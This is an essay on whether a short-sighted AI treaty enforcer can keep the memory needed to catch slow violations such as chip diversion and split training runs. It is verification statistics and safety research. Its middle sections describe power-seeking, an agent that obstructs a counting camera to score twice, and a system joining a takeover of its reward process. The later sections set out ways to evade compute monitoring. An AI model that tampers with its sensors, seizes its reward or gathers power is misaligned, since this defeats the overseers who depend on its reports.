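# Slow-Building Violations, Persistent Memory and the Short-Sighted AI Enforcer

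## What a short-sighted AI enforcer is and why memory is a problem for it

An AI enforcer is an AI system limited to detecting and stopping breaches of a fixed set of rules, such as a ban on secret AI development or on a class of weapons. The idea comes from proposals for a world with advanced AI, where governments would use machines to uphold a few important agreements. An enforcer has to be strong enough to stop people who resist it, which raises the question of what keeps it from gathering power for itself. One answer is to make it *myopic*, or short-sighted, so that it pursues only its current task. A system that gives no weight to the future has no reason to acquire allies, money or access that would only be useful later.

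Some violations take years. Suppose inspectors can count a company's monthly deliveries of AI chips to within one percent, and the company diverts half a percent of each delivery to a warehouse nobody visits. Each month's shortfall is within the margin of error, but after fifty months the warehouse holds a quarter of a month's deliveries. In a *slow-building violation* like this, each step looks permitted or falls within measurement error, and the breach shows only in the steps' sum or pattern. An inspector who remembered nothing from earlier visits would never find it. Catching it seems to require memory, and it isn't obvious that an enforcer can have that memory and stay short-sighted.

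### Enforcers built to last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe AI systems that uphold rules indefinitely in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years, provided most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. This is one of the easier examples because the system needn't handle every edge case as its creators would have, as long as it stops the egregious uses and leaves nearly all normal activity alone.

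Two years later, William MacAskill retold the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and made the enforcer more central. In his version, a dominant power first trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. The dominant power also stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working systems still hold to their goals as they learn. MacAskill compares this check to asking Madison and Hamilton a constitutional question in person. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

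None of these authors proposes a short-sighted enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues assume the opposite, that their dominant institution has a drive to keep its dominance, at least as a means to its other goals. It watches everyone else closely enough to prevent new weapons of mass destruction, a rival institution of similar strength, and any escape into uninhabited space. One would expect a weapons ban to involve the first of these, but the other two protect the enforcer.

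Finnveden and colleagues do run into the memory problem, but for a different reason: they worry that a system's values may drift as it learns. Their remedy is to reset systems often to a well-tested state, though they concede that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world." For tasks that need a lot of context over a long time, they suggest that AI systems with less context supervise the one with more. The supervisors might not judge every action correctly, but they could block the catastrophic ones. Tracking a slow build-up of computing power is such a task, so the enforcer is among the systems that Finnveden and colleagues find hardest to reset.

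### Why a long-lived enforcer might gather power

An enforcer whose goal is that nobody ever builds the banned thing can't prevent violations after someone switches it off. More sensors, more money and more control over suppliers would all make it more likely to succeed, whatever the ban covers. This pattern, in which very different final goals make the same means useful, is called *instrumental convergence*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does: a system that maximises its reward from now to the end of time does better if people can't turn it off, and better still if it controls enough of its surroundings to keep the electricity on.

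Researchers disagree about how far this goes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that "power would help" doesn't entail "the agent will pursue power", let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney models agents as moving through decision trees with unknown final goals and finds that power is a convergent means for them. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, which limits what the result can predict. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

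MacAskill's enforcer commands the police and the army from its first day, so it is close to the case where Tarsney expects the prediction to hold. Thorstad would reply that a well-made enforcer could have scruples too. That may be true, but designers who weren't sure of its scruples would want a second safeguard, and myopia could be one.

### The myopic objective

Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning is needed to say what myopia is. An *episode* is one bounded stretch of work, such as a single inspection, after which the developers score or reset the system. The *reward* is the score, a number. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the ordinary objective as the expected value of a sum of this form:

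r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. With γ at zero, every term after the first disappears and the system maximises r₀ alone, which is the strictest form of the *myopic objective*. A looser form counts all rewards within the current episode and none after it, so an enforcer could plan ahead within one inspection and still be myopic about the next.

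Without those terms, the AI has no reason to give up reward now for more later. Suppose an inspector can tamper with a sensor, losing one point today but gaining five tomorrow. Tampering is worth −1 + 4.95 = 3.95 under the ordinary objective with γ at 0.99, but −1 under the myopic one. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a small grid world along these lines, in which an agent earns reward for delivering a block and a camera counts deliveries. The agent with the ordinary objective learned to obstruct the camera and score twice, while the myopic agent delivered one block, as intended.

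Myopia does not reduce an inspector's incentive to raise today's score by fudging today's report. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also pair the myopic objective with non-myopic approval, a score given now by an overseer who judges how useful an action will be later. They caution that systems trained myopically can still learn behaviour that works over longer horizons, which is directly relevant to enforcers. For example, language models learn by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

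### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Myopic training, which concerns how developers score a system, is different from myopic thinking, which concerns what the resulting system takes into account when it acts. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the AI alignment forums, says that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but isn't sufficient for it.

A system can learn a broader goal than the one its training rewards. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. Its learned goal could be to get coins within those ten minutes or to get them over all time. If both goals earn the same reward, training does not directly favour the first.

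The training method can also produce non-myopic behaviour, even when the objective is myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had simple agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own future selves, with the discount factor set to zero so that only immediate reward counted. In Carlsmith's version, each day's agent can take one point for itself or give ten points to tomorrow's agent. A myopic agent should take the point every time. Agents trained with plain policy gradients, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, did so. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of what each action is worth, sometimes didn't. In one set of five, three learned to take the point and two learned to pass the points forward almost 90 percent of the time. These are toy agents and the result depends on the settings,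 but Krueger and colleagues conclude that making learners myopic is "non-trivial to implement."

A third difficulty is that nobody has precisely defined myopic thinking. The essay on open problems describes a button that gives an agent one point in this episode and takes away ten in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. Then its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make, so pressing would mean that it has probably already lost ten points in this episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode could therefore decide not to press, and its behavior would look like that of an agent that cares about the future.

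*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the span over which training actively pressures a model to care about consequences. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit people choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation or an inspection. The two often coincide, but calling a unit an episode doesn't confine training's incentives to it. For example, a single predicted word is not a language model's incentivized episode, because training also rewards computation that helps with later words. Or suppose a developer scores an enforcer after every inspection but, at the end of each year, keeps whichever copy has the best record. The intuitive episode is one inspection, while the incentivized episode may be closer to a year. Carlsmith thinks, however, that this yearly selection may exert much weaker pressure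 than the training within it.

Longer episodes would let the enforcer remember more without looking past the end of the episode, but they would also weaken the protection that myopia provides. If a violation takes a year to show and the episode is extended to a year, the enforcer could scheme for that whole year and still be myopic. Carlsmith notes that a reward-seeking system trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of its reward process, so long as the attempt paid off within the month. He also suspects that longer episodes make goals reaching beyond the episode somewhat more likely, since the system gets more practice in thinking ahead, though he admits to having trouble justifying the intuition.

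### What memory carries from one episode to the next

The remaining case is short episodes with information passing between them. *Persistent memory* here means any information left from one episode that the enforcer can read in a later one. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both the enforcer's notes to itself and a registry that someone else keeps.

AI agents already use this kind of memory. *Memorix* (2026) describes two common forms in software development: files of standing instructions that load before the agent starts work, and saved work, such as code patches and intermediate results, that the agent rereads in later sessions. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), such memory lets agents learn across tasks by carrying forward earlier decisions and constraints. Not all memory persists, however. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes factual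 memory, which records what an agent has learned about users and its surroundings, from experiential memory, which improves its problem-solving, and working memory, which manages information during a single task. An enforcer could have only working memory and start each inspection with no memory of earlier ones.

Memory could change what a system knows, what it can do and what it wants, and people tend to confuse the three. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into three matching components: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. In an enforcer's notes, the entry "Site 14 drew three percent more power than it declared" adds to what the system knows at the next inspection. A saved login for the site's power meters adds to what it can do. The entry "Keep the manager of Site 14 friendly until March" can change what it wants,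 because a system that follows it in a later episode is working toward a goal chosen in an earlier one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent state, allows for all three kinds of change by classifying stored items as evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment, only some of which look dangerous for myopia.

In theory, the first kind can persist without the third. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) designed an agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". At the start of each episode, it picks the model of the world that best fits everything it has seen in all earlier episodes, then acts to maximise reward in the current episode alone. Cohen et al. prove that, under a formal assumption they also examine with experiments, the agent eventually learns that meddling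 with the outside world earns it nothing, and so has no incentive to seek power there.

That proof depends heavily on the box. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves, so BoMAI already has its reward by the time any of its actions can affect the outside world. An enforcer couldn't work that way, because its job is to act on the outside world. BoMAI also requires far too much computation to run. And its design keeps the world-model separate from the objective, which a trained neural network may not do. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that an AGI's values could be spread through its heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, in which case learning new facts could also change its values.

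### The argument that memory undoes myopia

The case against the short-sighted enforcer can be put in four steps. It is reconstructed from the worries above and does not appear in full in any of the works discussed here.

1. Some violations show only across episodes.
2. Detecting them needs information from earlier episodes.
3. A system that carries such information will come to plan across episodes.
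4. So an enforcer either misses slow violations or stops being myopic.

The first two steps look nearly trivial, but the second is vague about how much information is involved and where it is stored. "Information from earlier episodes" might mean a complete archive of every visit or a single running total. It might be stored in the enforcer's own notes or in an external record that another body writes and guards. If the record is external, the enforcer can read about earlier episodes without carrying memory from one to the next, and step 3, as worded, no longer obviously applies.

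The argument depends mostly on step 3. That step is false as a claim about every possible system, since BoMAI carries its whole history and plans for only one episode. It could still hold for the systems people are likely to build. The leaky Q-learners and the coin collector give that prediction some support, though neither case shows that memory was to blame. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that goal-directedness requires a persistent state. If that is right, removing all persistent state would remove lasting goals, which is a good reason to reset an enforcer whose task allows it. But it doesn't follow that restoring some of the state would restore the goals. Step 3 needs that further claim, or at least a reason to expect it to hold for an enforcer that remembers no more than its job requires.

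## Violations that no single inspection shows

The case against the short-sighted enforcer starts from the claim that some violations show only across episodes. Some do, but fewer than one might expect, because a violation that takes years to build can still be obvious in a single inspection. A company that diverts half a percent of its AI chips every month has to put them somewhere, and an inspector who walked into its warehouse after fifty months would see the whole breach without remembering any earlier inspection.

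The warehouse is a *present trace*, a feature of the world today that reveals a violation, however slowly the violation developed. A hidden data centre leaves one too, since it draws power and gives off heat for as long as it runs. Other violations are *history-defined*, meaning that the rule itself refers to the past. Suppose a treaty caps the total computation used to train a model. Two models might fill files of the same size on identical disks, yet one could be illegal because its training took a hundred times as much computation. Testing them would give a hint, since more training usually makes a better model, but a better training method can have the same effect. An inspector has to know how each model was trained to tell which one broke the rule.

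An enforcer with no memory could in principle catch any violation that leaves a present trace, if it looked in the right place, but it would need to be given a record to catch one defined purely by past events. Most violations that worry treaty designers have elements of both.

### What a treaty would count

Proposals for AI treaties mostly regulate computing power, or *compute*. Researchers measure the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. These four would ban training runs outright at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

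The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Owners would also have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and researchers measure the power of other chips in "H100-equivalents".

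An inspector can check the 16-chip limit by counting chips, but the 10²⁴ FLOP limit applies to a total that builds up over weeks or years, possibly in several places.

### Chips that go missing a few at a time

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how slow diversion works. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of roughly $270,000 each. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled inside contracts worth millions of dollars. Each of these deals is tiny by industry standards, and the pattern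 appeared when C4ADS compared years of trade data and government records.

The same is true of a much bigger case. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it counted about 86,000. A visitor to those sites would have seen tens of thousands of chips in data centres and no sign that any were missing. The gap of about 50,000 appears only when someone compares Nvidia's count with the company's past imports. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

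Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal a discrepancy that opening a container at the port would not. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much diversion goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have detected between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a middle guess of 25 percent. It sets the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose the offender's earlier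 deals, if someone kept records of them.

An inspector needs records of past deliveries to notice that diverted chips are missing. If someone finds the chips in an undeclared building, their presence there is enough to show a violation without those records.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few places, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data as they work. *Distributed training* lets developers spread the work over more sites. In DiLoCo, one such method, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for a while, then exchanges a summary of the changes with the other sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that sites can train alone for up to 500 steps at a time, which cuts the data they exchange by a factor of 500 and reduces performance only slightly. The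 loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is like having a third less compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. But the compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. At those rates, they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI judges that training frontier models this way is technically feasible, but doubts that the groups doing it will gather enough chips this decade. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which came out in March, is a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over the internet. INTELLECT-1, an earlier project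 of this kind, had 10 billion. *Covenant-72B* performs about as well as some models of similar size trained in centralised clusters, though the training data and methods differed.

Epoch AI's doubts are about loose networks of small contributors. A government that already had the chips wouldn't need to recruit anyone and would probably use fewer, larger sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They think a state determined to cheat would willingly pay 30 percent more for that. Large companies also have reasons to make decentralized training work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and a team at Google is working on the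 technique in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

MIRI describes an evader who secretly collects thousands of chips and divides them into small groups, each below the registration limit. MIRI's treaty already forbids this, since it treats all chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, wherever they are, but the violation is hard to prove. An inspector who finds one group sees what looks like a legal cluster, and its owner can deny any connection to the rest. After simulating such networks, MIRI proposed a second limit, of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory per unregistered cluster. It estimates that this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites.

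No single site reveals this violation, but all the chips are running today, so inspecting every site at once would show the total. Memory becomes necessary when an inspector visits the sites in turn, because someone has to keep the earlier results until the last one comes in. Spreading the visits over months also lets the evader move chips from sites still on the list to sites the inspector has already cleared. Many inspectors could avoid both problems by visiting on the same day and adding their counts to a common tally. One visit could be enough if it turned up network traffic leading to the other sites, though MIRI concedes that an evader can disguise the traffic.

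### A training run cut into parts

A developer can also split a run over time. By MIRI's definition, 16 H100s have a combined peak speed of 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. If they run at 40 percent of that speed, the time they need to reach the banned total is

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

An inspector who visited on any day of those five years would find a cluster too small to need registering. Five years is long enough for the chips to go out of date, but a cheat could choose any mix of more sites and more time. A hundred such clusters working together would need 18 days if distributed training lost no efficiency.

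A developer can also get around a limit on further training by splitting the training into separate rounds. Twelve rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP each stay below the 10²³ limit but total more than 10²⁴. Between rounds, the developer might rename the model or pass it to another company. A careful treaty would count all the rounds as one, but its enforcer would then have to know about the earlier rounds. This is the clearest case of a history-defined violation, because the finished model contains no record of how many operations went into training it.

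The usual remedy is *compute accounting*. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a registry of the work its chips have done and lets a verifier check it, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

That argument also depends on memory. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it could do the run in about a month. Suppose its auditor can account for 95 percent of that time and accepts the remaining 36,000 chip-hours as unexplained. That is far too little for a banned run. But if the operator uses the whole margin every month, the run is finished in under twenty months, and an auditor who considers each month separately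 never objects. How long an auditor must keep adding up such margins is a statistical question.

Keeping good accounts also creates a security risk, because a log of everything a country's data centres have done would be valuable to its rivals. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that each added assurance in an AI treaty may expose strategic information, and that efforts to limit the exposure leave doubts. The problem is worse for rules about totals than for rules about size, because checking a total requires a record of past work rather than just a count.

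### Better algorithms on permitted chips

Training methods improve, so reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. They add that AI could speed this up by automating the research. An inspector who visits a licensed cluster every year sees the same chips, but if the threefold rate held for five years, a training run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

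Whether the developer has broken a rule depends on how the treaty defines the offence. If the treaty caps FLOP, the developer has complied, even though the cap no longer measures what its drafters cared about. If it bans dangerous capabilities, an inspector can check for a violation by testing what the model does today. The inspector needs access to the model, which a cheat would try to prevent, but doesn't need a memory of last year's model. The trend matters mainly to the people who set the threshold, and they can lower it without the enforcer remembering anything.

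The enforcer's job gets harder as the amount of hardware needed to train a dangerous AI falls, because smaller clusters become worth hiding. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents a US–Chinese agreement proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says this limits how long the plan can work. Once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university department's hardware, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal.

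### Looking for hidden data centres

A very large data centre is hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 120 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Sites above that size are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is far too big for the building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

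Power records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW load also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were deliberately concealing sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

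An archive can help inspectors find even a violation that is physically there today, because some of its traces fade. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which they expect to draw about 150 MW, including its servers and network switches. Satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working capsule except in shallow, calm water. Construction is easier to spot, because it requires shipyards that can make pressure vessels and some of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the necessary power cables. An inspector who looks after the ships have left may see only water, while satellite images from the previous year show the whole operation. Repairs would bring ships back, and large clusters need many repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3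 models on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than underground or disguised sites on land.

### Following the chips instead

Most ways of finding a site depend on its size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that regulators have been drawn to centralised training partly because its sites are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Distributed training removes that advantage, since twenty separate 6 MW sites would each be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

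Spreading a training run over a thousand buildings does much less to help a cheat who has to obtain the chips, because the run still needs them and each one came out of a factory. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could register each one as it leaves the production line and follow it through every sale to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which this approach fails, although stealing a few chips in transit becomes more worthwhile as the number needed for a violation falls.

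People can also expose a scattered project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among the ways to uncover both hidden data centres and large, decentralised collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect small sites to leave fewer traces because they employ few people. But MIRI estimates that a secret network under its rules would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one for setup and maintenance. Spreading a project out hides it from satellites but increases the number of people who could report it.

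Custody tracking is weakest at the start, because a registry can follow new chips from the factory but has to find those made before it began. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to an owning company and only 15 percent to a particular data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after more work, on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. A treaty would therefore need one thorough search at the start and an unbroken record afterwards. The search would look for present traces, and the record would serve as a kind of memory, which someone other than the enforcer could keep.

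### How long a covert project might have

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about that first search. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, finding most of them in enormous data centres and tracing the others through sales records. It calculates that a cheating government that trained the most dangerous AI it could on the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

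About 3 percent of the world's AI compute was smuggled into China under American export controls, which makes 1.5 percent look low. The comparison is loose, however, because those controls came with no chip registry and no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and China would presumably have to declare many of the smuggled chips if it joined a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, also reaches the fairly hopeful conclusion that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

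The project would need an estimated ten years, though it could stay hidden for more or less time than that. If the estimate is right, inspectors would have about a decade of small clues, such as an odd power bill, a missing crate, or a technician who resigns. An enforcer that forgot each clue before the next one arrived would waste most of that time. The table sorts the violations by whether detecting them requires information about past events.

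| Violation | What one inspection sees | What gives it away | Does detection need the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hidden data centre | Heavy power use and cooling equipment | The site itself | No, however slowly it was built |
| Better algorithms on permitted chips | The same legal hardware as before | Tests of the current model | No, if inspectors can test the model |
| Training spread over many small sites | One cluster below the limit | The total across sites, or traffic between them | No, if inspectors check all sites at once; yes, if they visit them in turn |
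| Underwater data centre | Little or nothing at the surface | Ships and shipyards during construction and repairs | Often, because the clearest traces fade |
| Chips diverted a few at a time | A plausible number of chips | The gap between deliveries and the current count | Yes, to notice the gap; no, once someone finds the chips |
| Training run cut into parts over time | A permitted run | The total computation spent on the model | Yes |

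## How much memory it takes to detect a slow violation

The second step of the case against the short-sighted enforcer is that detecting a slow violation requires information from earlier episodes. This is true for chips diverted a few at a time, but the amount can be tiny. In the simplest cases, one number per company is enough, and the inspector overwrites it every month.

### Keeping one running number

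Suppose again that a company receives 10,000 AI chips a month and diverts 50 of them, or half a percent. Each month an inspector compares the supplier's figure with a count of what arrived. The count has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 chips, so about two counts in three fall within 100 chips of the truth. Each month's error is independent of the others. The inspector will accept only one false alarm per 1,000 months.

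The simplest method is to judge each month separately. An honest company's reading comes out more than 309 chips short about once in 1,000 months, so the inspector has to ignore any smaller shortfall. If a company diverts 50 chips a month, its shortfall exceeds 309 in only about one month in 208. On average, the company goes undetected for more than 17 years and takes 10,400 chips.

The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does much better. It is a *sequential test*, one that adds up evidence over successive observations and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The inspector keeps a running number S, which starts at zero, and updates it every month:

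new S = max(0, old S + this month's shortfall − allowance)

If the result is negative, the inspector writes zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a lecture course at the University of the Aegean, recommends an allowance of half the shift to be detected. Here that allowance is 25 chips, or 0.25 standard deviations. With this allowance and one false alarm per 1,000 months, his table gives a limit of 8.585 standard deviations, or about 859 chips.

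If the first five shortfalls are −30, 120, −40, 90 and 160 chips, S takes the values 0, 95, 30, 95 and 230. When the company is honest, the errors tend to cancel and the allowance subtracts 25 from S each month, so S stays near zero most of the time. S rises by an average of 25 a month if the company diverts 50 chips a month.

At that pace S would need about 34 months to reach the limit. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which also allows for the resets and for the last reading overshooting the limit, gives a slightly shorter average delay:

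delay ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) ÷ 2d²

Here d is the average monthly rise, 0.25 standard deviations, and b is the limit plus 1.166, or 9.751, so 2db is about 4.876. The delay is (0.008 + 4.876 − 1) ÷ 0.125, or about 31 months. By then the company has taken 1,550 chips, roughly a seventh of what it could take under the single-month test.

The inspector keeps only one whole number between 0 and 859 from one month to the next. It fits in ten bits, less than two typed characters. Keeping a complete archive of readings would not improve detection of this violation, because no test with the same false-alarm rate catches a shift of the chosen size sooner, according to a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that Bourazas cites.

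It can still be useful afterwards, when someone wants to know when the diversion began. A second number, the date on which S was last at zero, gives a rough answer. In one of Bourazas's examples, the shift begins at the 11th sample and the alarm comes at the 13th. S was last at zero at the 7th, so the estimated start is the 8th, three samples too early.

### Counting the stock instead

An inspector who counted all the company's chips, not just the month's deliveries, could do without even the running number, because the latest count would reflect every chip taken so far. Suppose this count also has an error of 100 chips, and the inspector compares it with a fixed figure for what the company has declared. The shortfall is 50 chips after one month, 100 after two and 300 after six. With the alarm again set at 309 chips, it goes off after a little under six months on average, when the company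 has taken fewer than 300 chips.

The table gives the average delay before detection, and the number of chips taken by then, for companies that divert chips at different speeds. The CUSUM is still tuned to catch a diversion of 50 chips a month.

| Chips diverted per month | Single-month test | CUSUM | Count of the whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 months (5,500 chips) | 12 months (1,200 chips) | 3 months (340 chips) |
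| 50 | 208 months (10,400 chips) | 31 months (1,550 chips) | 6 months (280 chips) |
| 25 | 443 months (11,100 chips) | 95 months (2,400 chips) | 10 months (240 chips) |
| 10 | 717 months (7,200 chips) | 327 months (3,300 chips) | 19 months (190 chips) |

A company that slows down from 100 chips a month to 10 can take nearly three times as many chips before the CUSUM raises an alarm, though it has to wait 27 years. With the stock count, slowing down only reduces the number it takes.

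This comparison is too favorable to the stock count, because an error of 100 chips is one percent of a month's deliveries but only 0.05 percent of a stock of 200,000. If the inspector could count that stock only to within one percent, the error would be 2,000 chips and the average delay about 54 months, which is longer than with the CUSUM. A company could also borrow chips from another site on the day of the count. The method still depends on memory, too, because someone other than the inspector has to keep the declared figure.

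### Errors that don't cancel

All these figures assume that errors are independent from month to month. If a miscalibrated counter or a careless clerk makes this month's error resemble last month's, an honest company's running number climbs much more often. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 200 readings raises one per 38 when half of each error carries over into the next reading. The usual remedy is to estimate how much carries over, subtract it, and run the test on what is left.

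A constant error is harder to deal with. If the counter always reads 50 chips low, the readings look exactly like those of a company that diverts 50 chips. The enforcer can't tell the two apart however much it remembers, so someone has to check the counter. For this reason alone, an alarm should be investigated before anyone is penalized.

False alarms also add up across companies. An inspector who watches 1,000 honest companies, each with one false alarm per 1,000 months, will get one a month on average. Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer without adding as much delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Cutting the rate to one per million months for each company, a thousandfold reduction, less than triples the average delay for a diversion of 50 chips. That delay is still long, at about 86 months, or seven years.

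The same test works on computing time, such as the 36,000 chip-hours a month that an auditor might leave unexplained at a data centre with 1,000 H100s. Suppose the errors in honest accounts there fall in either direction, with a standard deviation of about that much. An operator who uses the whole margin every month for a banned training run then shifts the readings by one standard deviation. A CUSUM tuned to that shift, with one false alarm per 1,000 months, detects it after ten or eleven months, when the run is a little over half done.

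### Why the reference must stay fixed

Both the CUSUM and the stock count measure from a reference point, and they stop working if the company can move it. Suppose an inspector has no declared figure for a site and instead learns a baseline from the site's monthly counts, moving it 10 percent of the way toward each new count. The site's owner secretly adds 5 chips a month.

In the first month the count is 5 chips above the baseline. The baseline then rises by half a chip, so the gap between them the next month is 9.5 chips. Each month's gap is nine tenths of the previous one plus 5, so the gap settles at 50, because 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. The site has 600 extra chips after ten years and 3,000 after fifty, but the gap is still 50 chips, half the standard deviation of the count. An inspector who had kept the original baseline would have raised the alarm in less than three years on average.

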